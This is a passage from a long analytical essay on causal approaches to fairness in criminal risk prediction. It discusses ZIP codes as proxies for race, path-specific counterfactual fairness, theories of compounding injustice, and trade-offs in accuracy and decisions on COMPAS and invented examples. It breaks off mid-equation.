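
This argument goes too far. Someone may object to the policing route without knowing how much it contributes to the prediction, and the same objection can lead to quite different fair scores depending on that amount. We can't determine the size of each route's contribution by moral judgement. Hu allows that drawing a causal diagram might at least be useful in public discussion.

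### "No causation without manipulation"

An older objection is that race can't be a cause because nobody can change it. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, whose slogan was "No causation without manipulation", defined causes as treatments that researchers could in principle apply to the same person. Holland wrote in 1986 that an attribute can't be a cause, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit.

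This principle has many critics. The economist James Heckman said Holland had confused the practical problem of estimating an effect from data with the theoretical problem of defining it. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, describes the principle as a dogma that has discouraged researchers from calling race or sex a cause. According to Kohler-Hausmann, Clark and Madelyn Glymour's 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes" discusses when race and sex could count as causes even if causes must be interventions or events.

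The critics are right that practical limits on manipulating race don't settle whether the question makes sense, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees. She objects that the manipulation has no clear meaning.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, suggests that the problem with imagining a change of race is often that there are too many possible manipulations rather than too few. A researcher could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether the society has racial disparities at all. These are different experiments with different results. Weinberger adds that a rejected job applicant is presumably not asking what would have happened if they had lived their whole life as a member of another race. For a home ZIP code, however, the relevant change is close to a whole life lived as a member of another race.

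### Dividing race into parts

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of separable elements. A researcher then needs to change only an element that is relevant to the question and possible to change, rather than all of someone's race. Kohler-Hausmann, describing their paper, gives names, neighbourhoods and dialects as examples. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary of the work that also counts neighbourhood as a factor in a person's racial identity.

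Treating race as a bundle of elements seems to suit the ZIP code problem well. A researcher could send employers identical applications with different home addresses, and the difference in replies would be the effect of one element. ZIP code would be part of race, so the causal diagram would no longer have an arrow from race to ZIP code.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one of the "sticks" that make up race may change the effects of the others, since each one's effect may depend on the rest. For example, an address in a mostly Black area might affect an employer's opinion of Black and white applicants differently. Researchers can test this by varying both names and addresses on applications, but it is harder to test what an address would mean if cities were no longer segregated.

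Weinberger instead objects that the metaphor doesn't explain what makes something part of race. In the five-variable graph, a ZIP code affects Black and white residents in the same way. A researcher could therefore learn as much about the effect of address by changing a white resident's address as by changing a Black resident's. To call that effect an effect of race, the researcher has to appeal to the history of who lives where and why, and the bundle doesn't include that history.

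### Studying perceived race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested in 2011 that researchers should instead study how a decision-maker, such as a police officer, responds to the race they perceive. The treatment is then perceived race, and it occurs at the moment of perception. Researchers can treat anything that happened earlier as background and hold it constant.

This works quite well for police stops. In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of drivers stopped in daylight with that of drivers stopped after dark, when officers had more trouble seeing who was driving. A larger racial disparity in daylight would be evidence that officers took race into account.

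In a case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, a government expert used 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on warnings, citations and arrests. The judge was not satisfied, partly because the analysis didn't account for things like how drivers behaved towards the officer. But an officer's treatment of a driver after noticing their ethnicity can affect how the driver behaves, so adjusting for behaviour after that point could hide some of the discrimination.

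Asking what would happen if someone's race were perceived differently doesn't work well for housing history. A judge reading a risk score today can't have influenced where the defendant's grandparents could buy a house. Weinberger similarly points out that an employer's perception of an applicant's race can't explain the qualifications the applicant already has. Earlier lenders and estate agents did perceive race, but they made their decisions over decades, so there is no single moment of treatment.

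The approach also excludes past injustice by design. Greiner and Rubin say that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". A crime model that receives only ZIP codes has no input for perceived race, so on this definition race would have no effect on its scores. Kohler-Hausmann notes that decisions about how to allocate patrols between neighbourhoods don't fit the method either.

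Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but argue that doing so requires a theory of race and of fairness. For instance, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's CV than on a white applicant's, because segregation has made schools unequal. Researchers then have to decide whether the two applicants are alike.

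### Weinberger's defence of causal tests

Weinberger thinks that critics such as Kohler-Hausmann are right about the complexity of race but wrong to reject causal tests of discrimination. In the CV experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the names on the CVs because employers treat names as signals of race. They chose the names using birth records and a survey. They left out some disproportionately African American names, such as Maurice and Jerome, because respondents didn't recognise them as such.

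Weinberger calls this signal manipulation. If C is the category, S the signal and Y the outcome, the researcher keeps the applicant's race the same, changes S to the value it would normally have if C were different, and then observes Y.

The method doesn't require race to be biological, because race can be a social status and still affect how people treat someone. Similarly, authenticity affects a painting's price, even though that effect depends on social conventions. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test this, but a researcher could describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offered.

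This is a good answer to the claim that social construction rules out causal tests. Weinberger also argues that the law needs such tests, because otherwise courts couldn't tell race discrimination from an employer's personal dislike of someone.

However, Weinberger says the method works only when researchers can isolate the relevant signals. After a 2016 US presidential debate, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more, partly because he smiled so much. But people may judge the same smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fair test might have to change the smile too, and then perhaps many other things. Without a clear limit on these changes, researchers can't clearly say what changing gender would do.

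ZIP codes are difficult for a related reason: a home address is a signal of race, but also of income, policing and much else. Weinberger says that redlining and similar practices are more complicated than the cases in the article, and that signal manipulation can't separate the influence of race from that of class. Signal manipulation could show whether an official was using an address as a code for race, but not how much of a neighbourhood's arrest rate is due to race.

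### Causal questions that don't change anyone's race

Several useful questions about ZIP codes avoid the problem. The simplest is "What would the model predict if the same person had a different address?" A developer can answer this exactly by changing the ZIP code and running the model again. For the model that predicted 2Z, changing Z from 3 to 1 lowers the prediction from 6 to 2. This shows how much the ZIP code affects the prediction, but not why.

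Another question is how moving would affect a person's chance of arrest. If a city held a lottery that helped some families move, researchers could compare winners with losers. Winners might move to areas with fewer patrols, better conditions or both, so the comparison wouldn't separate the effect of patrols from the effect of conditions.

Researchers can also ask what would happen if a city changed its policing. Suppose the city with two types of ZIP code has equal numbers of Black and white residents, so that 46% of all residents live under heavy policing. The city now gives every resident a 46% chance of heavy policing, wherever they live, and living conditions stay the same. An arrest still requires both heavy policing and bad conditions:

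| | Black residents | White residents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share living in bad conditions | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| Arrest rate before | 49% | 25% | 24 points |
| Arrest rate with equal policing | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

Equal policing would reduce the gap in arrests from 24 points to 11. We can calculate this, unlike the path-specific effect, without knowing where anyone would have lived if their race had been different. The calculation still assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that changing patrols wouldn't change living conditions.

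A developer can make a similar correction to an individual score. If half the city's residents are Black and the background terms average zero, average policing in the worked example is 1. Giving the Black resident that level of policing instead of 4 lowers the score from 8 to 5. The new score is lower than the path-specific score of 6 because the correction also removes differences in policing that have nothing to do with race.

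Some broader questions also don't require imagining a change in someone's race. *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) discusses when a regression can estimate how much racial inequality would remain if Black and white people had the same range of socioeconomic circumstances early in life. Loi and colleagues propose a test based on hypothetically removing unjust processes instead of changing race.

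Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object even to some of these questions. They say that if Black and white families lived in equally prosperous neighbourhoods, we would have no reason to expect race to have the same meaning or effects as it does now. This is a serious problem for predictions about a society without segregation, but much less so for predictions about a city that moves a few patrols, because a change that small would hardly alter what race means there.

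## Who decides which pathways are unfair, and on what grounds?

Even if an analyst can define and estimate the effect of race along each pathway, someone still has to decide which pathways are unfair, and the methods take that decision as an input. Chiappa and Gillam, for example, state in one sentence that an effect of sex on admission is not unfair when it runs through choice of department, and they build their method on that premise. Tschantz leaves the question of which attributes a model may not use by proxy to "domain experts, democratic processes, or public opinion".

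### The same model can pass or fail

In the worked example, a Black resident scored 8 under the formula P + 2C, where P is policing and C is living conditions. The table tests that formula and three others against every possible list of unfair routes, keeping the rest of the equations the same:

| Score | Neither route unfair | Only policing unfair | Only living conditions unfair | Both unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
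| P + 2C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| P | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| P − 2C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last formula might come from a scheme that makes allowances for hardship. Being Black raises the score by 2 through policing and lowers it by 2 through living conditions. These effects cancel when race changes along both pathways, so counting more pathways as unfair doesn't always make the test stricter.

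A company selling a model with the formula 2C could truthfully claim that the model satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness if the company also chose which pathways count as unfair. The claim means little unless the company publishes its list of unfair pathways and the reasons for it.

Experts can help with part of the decision. A criminologist may know whether unemployment leads to burglary, but that doesn't settle whether a judge should hold unemployment against a defendant. An elected body has a better claim to make that judgement for a public agency. However, most voters may live in places that the model scores as low risk, so a mistake would do them little harm.

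Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, traces disagreements about proxies to two deeper ones. The first is about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. On one view, race has to be among the decision-maker's own reasons. A model has no reasons, so a ZIP code would be a proxy only if a person chose it to select by race. Neither route through the ZIP code would then normally count as discrimination. On the other view, race only has to be among the causes of the decision, so both routes could count.

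The second disagreement is about why the law protects traits like race. Hellman argues that calling something a proxy for race means treating its use like using race itself, so people need to know why using race is wrong before they can say what else is wrong for the same reason.

### Choice and relevance

A pathway might be accepted as fair because the person chose the mediator, which is why Kusner and colleagues were willing to accept the route through department choice. Residents don't choose how many officers patrol their street, so the policing route is unfair by this standard. The route through living conditions is a little less clear. Adults make some choices about work and housing, but a child in South, the invented area with more offences, didn't choose the local schools or employers.

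Lack of choice can't be enough to make a pathway unfair. Nobody chooses their age, but age was one of the better predictors in Philadelphia's probation tool, and excluding it would make the tool a good deal less accurate.

Another ground is whether the mediator is relevant to the purpose of the decision. Nabi and Shpitser used it when they accepted an effect of gender through a strength test for construction workers. If a tool is meant to predict offending, living conditions are relevant because they affect how many offences people commit, but policing is not, because it mainly affects how many offences the police record. This ground treats the two routes differently, which fits the common reaction to the scores in South and to those in East, where police simply caught more offenders.

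But the result depends on how an agency describes its purpose. If the purpose is to predict arrests, policing is as relevant as living conditions. Jail administrators planning how many beds to prepare have a good reason to forecast arrests, including those due to extra patrols, but a judge deciding whom to detain does not.

Predictive value alone can't make a pathway fair, because that would also excuse using race directly. Hellman points out that race itself can help predict who will repay a loan or reoffend, and that the law restricts its use even when using it would be rational.

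### Links that injustice created

A third ground is the origin of the link between race and the mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts two definitions of a proxy that classify ZIP codes differently. Prince and Schwarcz count a variable as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected attribute. By that definition, ZIP code isn't a proxy for race in lending, since it also contains information about wealth and income. By the other, a variable is a proxy if past discrimination explains the correlation, so ZIP code qualifies because of housing discrimination.

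Hellman proposed a version of the second definition and later criticised it. Suppose a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership clearly stands in for the forbidden information, even though injustice isn't needed to explain why people with the disease join. An unjust origin therefore can't be the only reason to object to a pathway, though it may be a good one.

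This ground has a more specific difficulty in the ZIP code graph because both routes use the arrow from race to ZIP code, the link that segregation most clearly created. If one unjust link makes a whole pathway unfair, both routes are unfair.

Treating the routes differently requires looking at the arrows that leave the ZIP code. The arrow to policing is unjust if the city patrols an area heavily because Black people live there, but perhaps not if residents asked for the patrols. Likewise, the arrow to living conditions is unjust if officials underfunded local schools, but perhaps not if a factory closed because demand for its product fell. These facts may differ between neighbourhoods in the same city, so a single citywide label could be wrong in many places.

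### Adding to an earlier wrong

The fourth ground is that a decision can compound a past injustice. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that a person or institution does this if it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby makes the harm worse. For example, victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges a woman more for this reason adds a financial loss to the harm of the abuse.

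Both parts of the definition matter. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts Hellman's example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new business makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur compounds the wrong only if the robbery or the competitor's difficulties were a reason for opening. In another of Hellman's examples, which is closer to crime prediction, having been abused as a child predicts reoffending. A state that uses this history to refuse someone early release adds to the harm of the abuse, and Hellman thinks the state has a strong reason to leave the history out of the model.

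Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that the data record accurately. The two routes fit this distinction. If unjust policing inflates the arrest figures in East, better data would correct the error. If unjust school funding has led to more offences in South, the data may already be accurate, leaving no error to correct. Hellman argues that a decision-maker can compound either kind of injustice, so someone who accepts the route through living conditions because it is relevant may still have reason to object to it.

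Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman gives the example of someone whose partner has become abusive after being abused. Leaving would add to the partner's suffering, but the danger justifies leaving. In hiring, Hellman says, the principle may help only candidates who fall just short of their competitors. A judge could similarly let it decide borderline cases without ignoring clear evidence of danger.

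Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Many of Hellman's examples involve people who are badly off through no fault of their own, and we already have a reason not to make such people worse off, whether injustice or bad luck caused their problems. In one of Hellman's own cases, Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and brother are in prison. Many people would hesitate to count this against him at a parole hearing, even if family criminality predicts reoffending and nobody has wronged him. Hellman accepts that there may be a similar reason not to compound misfortune. If so, someone in South whose area declined by chance may have much the same complaint as someone whose area declined because of redlining.

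Eidelson prefers to focus on future effects. When advantages and disadvantages follow racial lines, people come to rely on stereotypes, and hardship becomes concentrated among families and neighbours who depend on one another. Accurate selection can reinforce this pattern without treating any individual unfairly. On this view, it matters little which pathway raised a Black resident's score. Jailing more Black residents reinforces the pattern, but so does leaving more of them exposed to violence.

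The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has also criticised Hellman's principle. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he considers the complaint that tools such as COMPAS compound injustice, and argues that some of the appeal of the duty not to compound injustice comes from a separate "proportionality duty".

Who makes the decision may also matter. The life insurer didn't abuse its customer, but governments in the United States helped segregate housing and now run the courts that use risk scores. Duus-Otterström and Kelly, in *Injustice and the Right to Punish*, say there is reason to be wary of the idea that a state may inflict deserved or socially useful suffering on people it seriously disadvantages. This strengthens the objection to punitive decisions by the state, whichever pathway raised the score.

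### Crime records and cameras

Loi and colleagues think all these grounds miss something. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

If violent crime is more common in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops. Yet the system based on records seems less fair to Loi and his co-authors, and they ask why.

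They use ZIP code and crime as an example of a morally problematic pathway, and contrast it with a genetic marker that correlates with race and helps predict a health outcome. But they argue that causal accounts of fairness can't explain why the cameras seem better. Race affects the output of both systems, because segregation and disinvestment affected where crime occurs. Hellman's principle has the same difficulty, because both systems add the burdens of policing to earlier disadvantages.

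Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference either. Even if police demanded stronger evidence before acting on historical records, so that both systems had the same rate of false alarms, Loi and his co-authors think the system using those records would still seem worse. Prediction isn't always objectionable either, since few people mind if police send extra officers to a large public event.

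Their explanation is that historical records are informative only because of injustice, while camera footage would be informative without it. They turn this into a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether this mechanism is part of structural injustice, meaning lasting disadvantage that social arrangements such as segregation produce.
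3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

For historical crime records, they describe this chain of causes:

Minority neighbourhood → redlining → segregation → disinvestment → underfunded schools → limited employment → concentrated poverty → more crime

Without redlining and segregation, the chain would break, and past crime in a neighbourhood would probably say little about future crime there. The records therefore fail. A busy station is different:

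Busy location → many people → anonymity and distraction → more crime

Pickpockets would go to crowded stations even in a just society, so records of thefts at a station pass the test. Camera footage also passes, because a camera's ability to record an event doesn't depend on how the neighbourhood became poor.

Loi and colleagues think that risk tools based on past arrests, address and employment would fail the test, because they would lose much of their accuracy in a just society. A tool could still pass if it used only facts about the case, such as the severity of the offence, threats made during it, or a stated intention to flee.

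They are less clear about place-based tools. They object to PredPol because it relies on long-standing clusters of crime, but they accept a tool that responds to several break-ins on one block over a few nights. PredPol's aftershock method was meant to detect that kind of pattern. One part of a tool's forecast may therefore pass the test while another fails.

### Which just world?

Loi and his co-authors think the test avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because it removes an unjust process and leaves race unchanged. They anticipate the reply that segregation is just as entangled with everything else as race is. They answer that many mechanisms would clearly survive removing segregation, including eyewitnesses' ability to see and remember a suspect. For harder cases, they ask only for reasonable confidence based on the available evidence.

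That is a fair answer to doubts about our knowledge of other worlds. It doesn't settle which injustices to remove. In the city with two types of ZIP code, 90% of residents in type 1 areas live in bad conditions, compared with 10% in type 0 areas. Suppose that 20% of people in bad conditions offend, and 10% of people in good conditions:

| World | Offending rate in type 1 and type 0 areas | Offending rate in bad and good conditions |
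|---|---|---|
| Actual city | 19% and 11% | 20% and 10% |
| Race no longer affects where people live | 19% and 11% | 20% and 10% |
| Half the residents of every area live in bad conditions | 15% and 15% | 20% and 10% |
| Nobody lives in bad conditions | 10% and 10% | No comparison possible |

If the only injustice is that race affects where people live, ZIP code passes the test, because poor areas would still have more crime. If the concentration of hardship is also unjust, ZIP code fails, but a direct measure of living conditions passes. If the hardship itself is unjust, both fail. Loi and colleagues include concentrated poverty in their causal chain, so they probably have one of the last two cases in mind. Someone who thinks a just society could have poor neighbourhoods would disagree, and the test cannot settle that disagreement.

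Their medical examples raise a similar question about the route through living conditions. Suppose a drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which is more common in some groups because of injustice. Diabetes passes the test because the drug would work less well in diabetic patients even in a just world. Low income fails if it predicts worse results only because poor patients can't get to appointments or store their medicine.

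As a predictor of crime, poverty could resemble either diabetes or the missed appointments. It is like diabetes if hardship makes people more likely to steal in any society, and like the missed appointments if it does so only where people have no fair chance of a decent job. Whether the living conditions pathway is unfair depends partly on which of these is true.

The test and Hellman's principle also give different results in the diabetes case. Loi and his co-authors accept that refusing the drug to these patients compounds an injustice, even though the evidence passes the test. Someone who uses both grounds will sometimes have to decide which matters more.

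### Evidence with mixed causes

Most evidence about neighbourhoods has both just and unjust causes. For example, a formerly redlined area with a busy station might have 60 thefts a month, compared with 10 in an ordinary area. Crowds at the station might account for 30 of the extra 50, and the effects of disinvestment for the other 20.

It isn't obvious whether these records pass the test. Loi and his co-authors say that historical crime data fail because their predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and 20 of these thefts have an unjust cause. But the test is whether the evidence would still be informative in a just world, and these records would be, because the station would still have 40 thefts compared with 10 elsewhere.

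A better test would be a matter of degree. The police could use 40 as their forecast when they decide how heavily to patrol the station, leaving out the 20 thefts that come from disinvestment. However, someone would have to estimate the 20, which requires the same kind of causal evidence as a path-specific correction. A yes-or-no test avoids the estimate but discards or keeps too much.

### Could finer labels give the same answer?

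A defender of path-specific methods can reach the same verdict on the cameras by drawing a more detailed graph. In it, race affects patrols through two chains:

Race → ZIP code → living conditions → past crimes → forecast → patrols

Race → ZIP code → living conditions → current crime → camera footage → patrols

The defender can call the first pathway unfair and the second fair. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, a current crime would be a resolving variable, one that race influences in a way people accept. Thefts caused by crowds at a station aren't a problem either if the crowds are unrelated to race, because Chiappa and Gillam's correction leaves the crowds' influence in place.

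Loi and his co-authors are right that the graph gives no reason for labeling a pathway fair or unfair, but they are wrong if they mean that no path-specific account could treat the two systems differently. Their test supplies one possible reason for the labels, but there are others. For instance, the victim of a current crime needs help now, which might justify sending officers regardless of what made the footage informative.

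Loi and colleagues' test is therefore more useful for choosing labels than for replacing path-specific methods, although the two don't cover all the same cases. Suppose officials unjustly neglected a white mining town, and crime rose there. If race played no part, a method that protects only race would leave the town's high scores unchanged, while the test would count against using them punitively. But the test doesn't produce corrected scores, so an agency that wants them needs another method.

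### Punitive and supportive uses

When evidence fails, Loi and his co-authors recommend more caution rather than a ban if the use is punitive, such as sending patrols to stop people or restricting someone's liberty. If the use is supportive, they think failure is an additional reason to use the evidence, because the help would go to people whom injustice has harmed. For example, a city could use the same crime records to choose where to install better street lighting, support neighbourhood watch groups or pay for community mediation.

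If they are right, an agency shouldn't apply one list of unfair pathways to every decision. Blocking the policing route lowers the Black resident's score from 8 to 6. That helps the resident if a judge detains people who score 7 or more, but it takes away a place if a job programme uses the same threshold to offer places. For the job programme, the agency might reasonably keep the route through living conditions, since the programme is meant to relieve hardship.

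The distinction is often hard to apply to policing. Loi and his co-authors concede that officers can be supportive if they act like helpful neighbours, and that people might then object less to the use of crime records. But the same patrol can make a shopkeeper safer and subject a teenager to a pointless search. Being refused help can also be a burden, as it was for anyone whom a High Risk forecast kept out of Durham's Checkpoint programme. An agency therefore needs to look at how a score affects each person, whatever it calls the programme.

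### The case for protecting residents

Another view is that a forecast should be judged mainly by whether it protects people. A woman at risk of robbery has a claim to protection, and that claim is no weaker because segregation helped cause the robberies. The people at risk are often neighbours of the people with high scores, so they may have suffered the same injustice. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) say that predictive algorithms can make decisions both fairer and more efficient under the right circumstances, but can also entrench disparities.

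Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that excluding inputs that correlate closely with race is "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive". She attributes the inequality to prediction itself, which uses an unequal past to make guesses about the future.

The invented city shows what is at stake for victims. Suppose that North, East and South have 1,000 residents each, and that the city has 40 officers to divide between them:

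| Basis for dividing the officers | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded arrests | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Actual offences | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal shares, with both routes blocked | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Allocating officers in proportion to recorded arrests gives East as many as South, even though South has twice as many offences. Blocking the policing route corrects this by moving officers to South. Blocking the living conditions route as well moves them away again, leaving South with one officer for every 15 offences and North with one for every 7.5. Concern for victims therefore supports the same conclusion as relevance, that the effect of policing should be removed and the effect of living conditions kept.

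This is a strong argument when a city is deciding where to offer protection, provided that patrols prevent crime and officers treat residents properly. If patrols mainly produce searches and arrests for minor offences, the forecast harms people in South and brings them little benefit.

The argument is weaker when a court is deciding whether to detain a particular person. Detention may also prevent crimes, but it harms someone who might never have committed another offence. Most of Philadelphia's High Risk forecasts, for example, turned out to be wrong. A resident of South could consistently want more officers nearby and want judges to ignore the neighbourhood when they set bail, because taxpayers across the city would pay for the patrols, while the burden of detention would fall mostly on one person.

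## What happens to predictions and decisions when a pathway is blocked?

When an agency blocks a pathway it considers unfair, its predictions will usually match past records less well, and it will detain, supervise or release different people. The size of these changes depends on which pathway it blocks, the method it uses, and how many people have scores near the cutoff for a decision.

### Blocking the direct effect of race in the COMPAS data

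Most tests on crime data use ProPublica's file on people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County. It gives each person's age, gender, race, criminal record and COMPAS score, and whether official records show that they reoffended within two years.

Nabi and Shpitser used the Black and white defendants in this file. In their graph, race affects reoffending directly and through prior convictions, and age and gender are background variables. They assumed, for illustration, that the effect through convictions is fair and the direct effect is not. In their ordinary model, a white defendant's odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if the defendant had been Black with the same convictions. They then required this odds ratio to be between 0.95 and 1.05.

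In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim used nearly the same graph but studied false alarms, which are predictions that someone will reoffend when they don't. They wanted race to have almost no direct effect on the chance of a false alarm. That effect was hard to measure because they were comparing people with the same actual outcome, and prior convictions affect that outcome. No other variable in the graph let them adjust for this, so they dropped convictions as an input and then blocked the direct effect.

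| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser: no constraint | 67.8% |
| Nabi and Shpitser: direct effect limited | 66.4% |
| Nabi and Shpitser: race left out | 64.0% |
| Zhang and Bareinboim: no constraint | 74.6% |
| Zhang and Bareinboim: equal false alarm rates | 73.7% |
| Zhang and Bareinboim: convictions left out, direct effect blocked | 72.1% |

In Nabi and Shpitser's study, limiting the direct effect of race lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while leaving race out of the model lowered it by 3.8. They expected leaving race out to do more harm, because race is informative and the constrained model can still use some of that information. But 3.8 points is surprisingly large for a variable with a modest direct effect, and they give no margins of error. Zhang and Bareinboim's loss of 2.5 points is also hard to interpret, since some of it probably comes from leaving out convictions.

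Zhang and Bareinboim also found a good reason to look at pathways separately. On artificial data, they trained a model that halved the racial gap in false alarm rates with no loss of accuracy, but the direct effect of race grew from 0.38 to 0.62. The gap still shrank because effects along other pathways offset the direct effect. When they instead halved the effect along each pathway, the direct effect fell to 0.19 and accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.1%.

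None of these tests included defendants' neighbourhoods. ProPublica's usual file doesn't have them, so Jabri had to add addresses from court records. In a graph where convictions are the only mediator, any effect of race that doesn't pass through convictions counts as part of the "direct" effect. Suppose police patrol someone's street heavily. Nabi and Shpitser accept the patrols' influence if it comes through past convictions, but limit it if the patrols raise the chance of another arrest in some other way. So a city can't learn from these results what it would lose by blocking the policing route.

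Nabi and Shpitser's estimate for COMPAS itself has the same problem. They built a model of its scores from age, gender and convictions, and estimated that being Black instead of white would directly multiply the odds by 2.1. They concluded that the tool was probably "severely discriminatory". But COMPAS also asks about work, friends and drug use, so the answers to those questions may account for some of this "direct" effect.

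### How much accuracy does each pathway account for?

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim give a more general way to measure these losses in accuracy. They train the best predictor they can with a pathway open, then again with it blocked, and call the increase in error the path-specific excess loss. The increase depends on which other pathways they have already blocked. Three pathways can be blocked in six different orders, so they average the increase over all six.

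The COMPAS graph is the same as in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, with criminal record and charge as mediators and age and gender as the source of the spurious effect. AUROC measures the model's accuracy as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend.

| Effect blocked | Accuracy lost (AUROC) | Reduction in the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
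| Direct effect of race | Negligible | Not stated |
| Effect through criminal record and charge | About 12% | 5% |
| Association with age and gender | About 6% | 3% |

Blocking the association with age and gender reduces the gap by about half a point for each point of accuracy lost, slightly more than blocking the effect through the criminal record does. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore suggest that a court could block this association and the direct effect but keep the effect through the record.

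Blocking every pathway would make the predictions much worse, as expected, because the model has no other inputs. If the figures are percentage points, the total loss is about 18 points. A tool with an AUROC of 70% would fall to 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

But some of the lost accuracy comes from the method used to block a pathway. In the paper's linear example, blocking the indirect effect gives the mediator no weight. Suppose a person's record is W = X + U, where X is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, half the defendants are Black, and U has a variance of 1. The outcome is W plus random error. A model that ignores the record adds 1.25 to the average squared error. A model that subtracts only the part due to race, and predicts from U and a constant, adds 0.25. Four fifths of the first model's added error therefore comes from discarding information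 unrelated to race. To avoid this kind of loss, Chiappa and Gillam correct each variable instead of leaving it out.

Plečko and Bareinboim say their method also works for finer pathways. In principle, a city could use it to estimate how much predictive accuracy it would lose by blocking the policing route and how much by blocking the living conditions route, but only if it could identify the effect along each one.

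### Policies that everyone would reject

A less accurate prediction matters mainly because of the decisions it leads to. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study those decisions directly in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about causal definitions of fairness.

The analysis uses Pareto dominance to compare policies. One policy Pareto dominates another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If everyone prefers it, it strongly dominates. The people whose preferences count here agree on who should come first within each racial group and on who is worth choosing at all, but they may disagree about how much racial diversity matters.

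The main example is a college that wants to admit students who will graduate. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their admissions test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. It decides to allow race to affect admission through preparation, but not through the more direct effect that opportunities such as access to coaching have on test scores.

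Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found that the best policy meeting this requirement was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission. With the same number of places, other policies both admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates. Anyone who wanted more graduates and didn't object to more diversity would have rejected the lottery.

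They then prove that this is typical. Under mild conditions, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that strongly dominates it. "Almost every" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero, just as a dart thrown at a square could land exactly on a given line but has zero probability of doing so. A tiny change in the data will generally turn an exception into a population where every fair policy is dominated.

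Roughly speaking, a policy that no other policy dominates must set a cutoff for each racial group and choose everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, setting one cutoff determines the other, so only one number can be adjusted. The fairness requirement imposes several separate conditions, and a cutoff that satisfies one will satisfy the rest only by coincidence.

An invented example shows what domination could look like in a courthouse. The court has 500 Black defendants, 150 with long records, and 500 white defendants, 100 with long records. If released, 40% of those with long records would commit a violent offence, compared with 10% of everyone else. The jail has room for 200 defendants.

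| Policy | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Violent offenders detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain 20% of all defendants by lottery | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Detain 60% of those with long records, chosen by lottery | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The policy that uses records detains fewer people of each race than the general lottery and prevents more violence. Someone who wants fewer Black people in jail, fewer people in jail overall or fewer victims should prefer it. However, Black defendants are 60% of the people it detains, compared with 50% under the lottery. Someone who cares mainly about that percentage could still prefer the lottery.

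The theorem also doesn't show how much better the dominating policy is, so the difference could be trivial. It applies when the unfair effect has to be exactly zero, while Nabi and Shpitser allowed a small effect. Nor does it cover people who judge a policy partly by the reasons behind its decisions. A defendant may object to losing their liberty because of a patrol schedule even if the policy produces good results overall. The theorem shows that meeting this objection usually means accepting worse results, but it doesn't show that the sacrifice is too great.

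### Why a risk tool might have only age left

The lottery in the admissions example follows from another theorem, which is more damaging in practice. That theorem covers the strict version of path-specific fairness, which must hold for every set of people with identical data.

Take a tool that puts each defendant's record into one of two categories, long or short. Suppose that changing race along the unfair pathways would leave 70% of people with long records in the same category and move the other 30% to the short category. Let L be the chance that the tool recommends detention for someone with a long record, and S the chance for someone with a short one. Fairness requires that people with long records have the same average chance after the change:

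L = 0.7L + 0.3S

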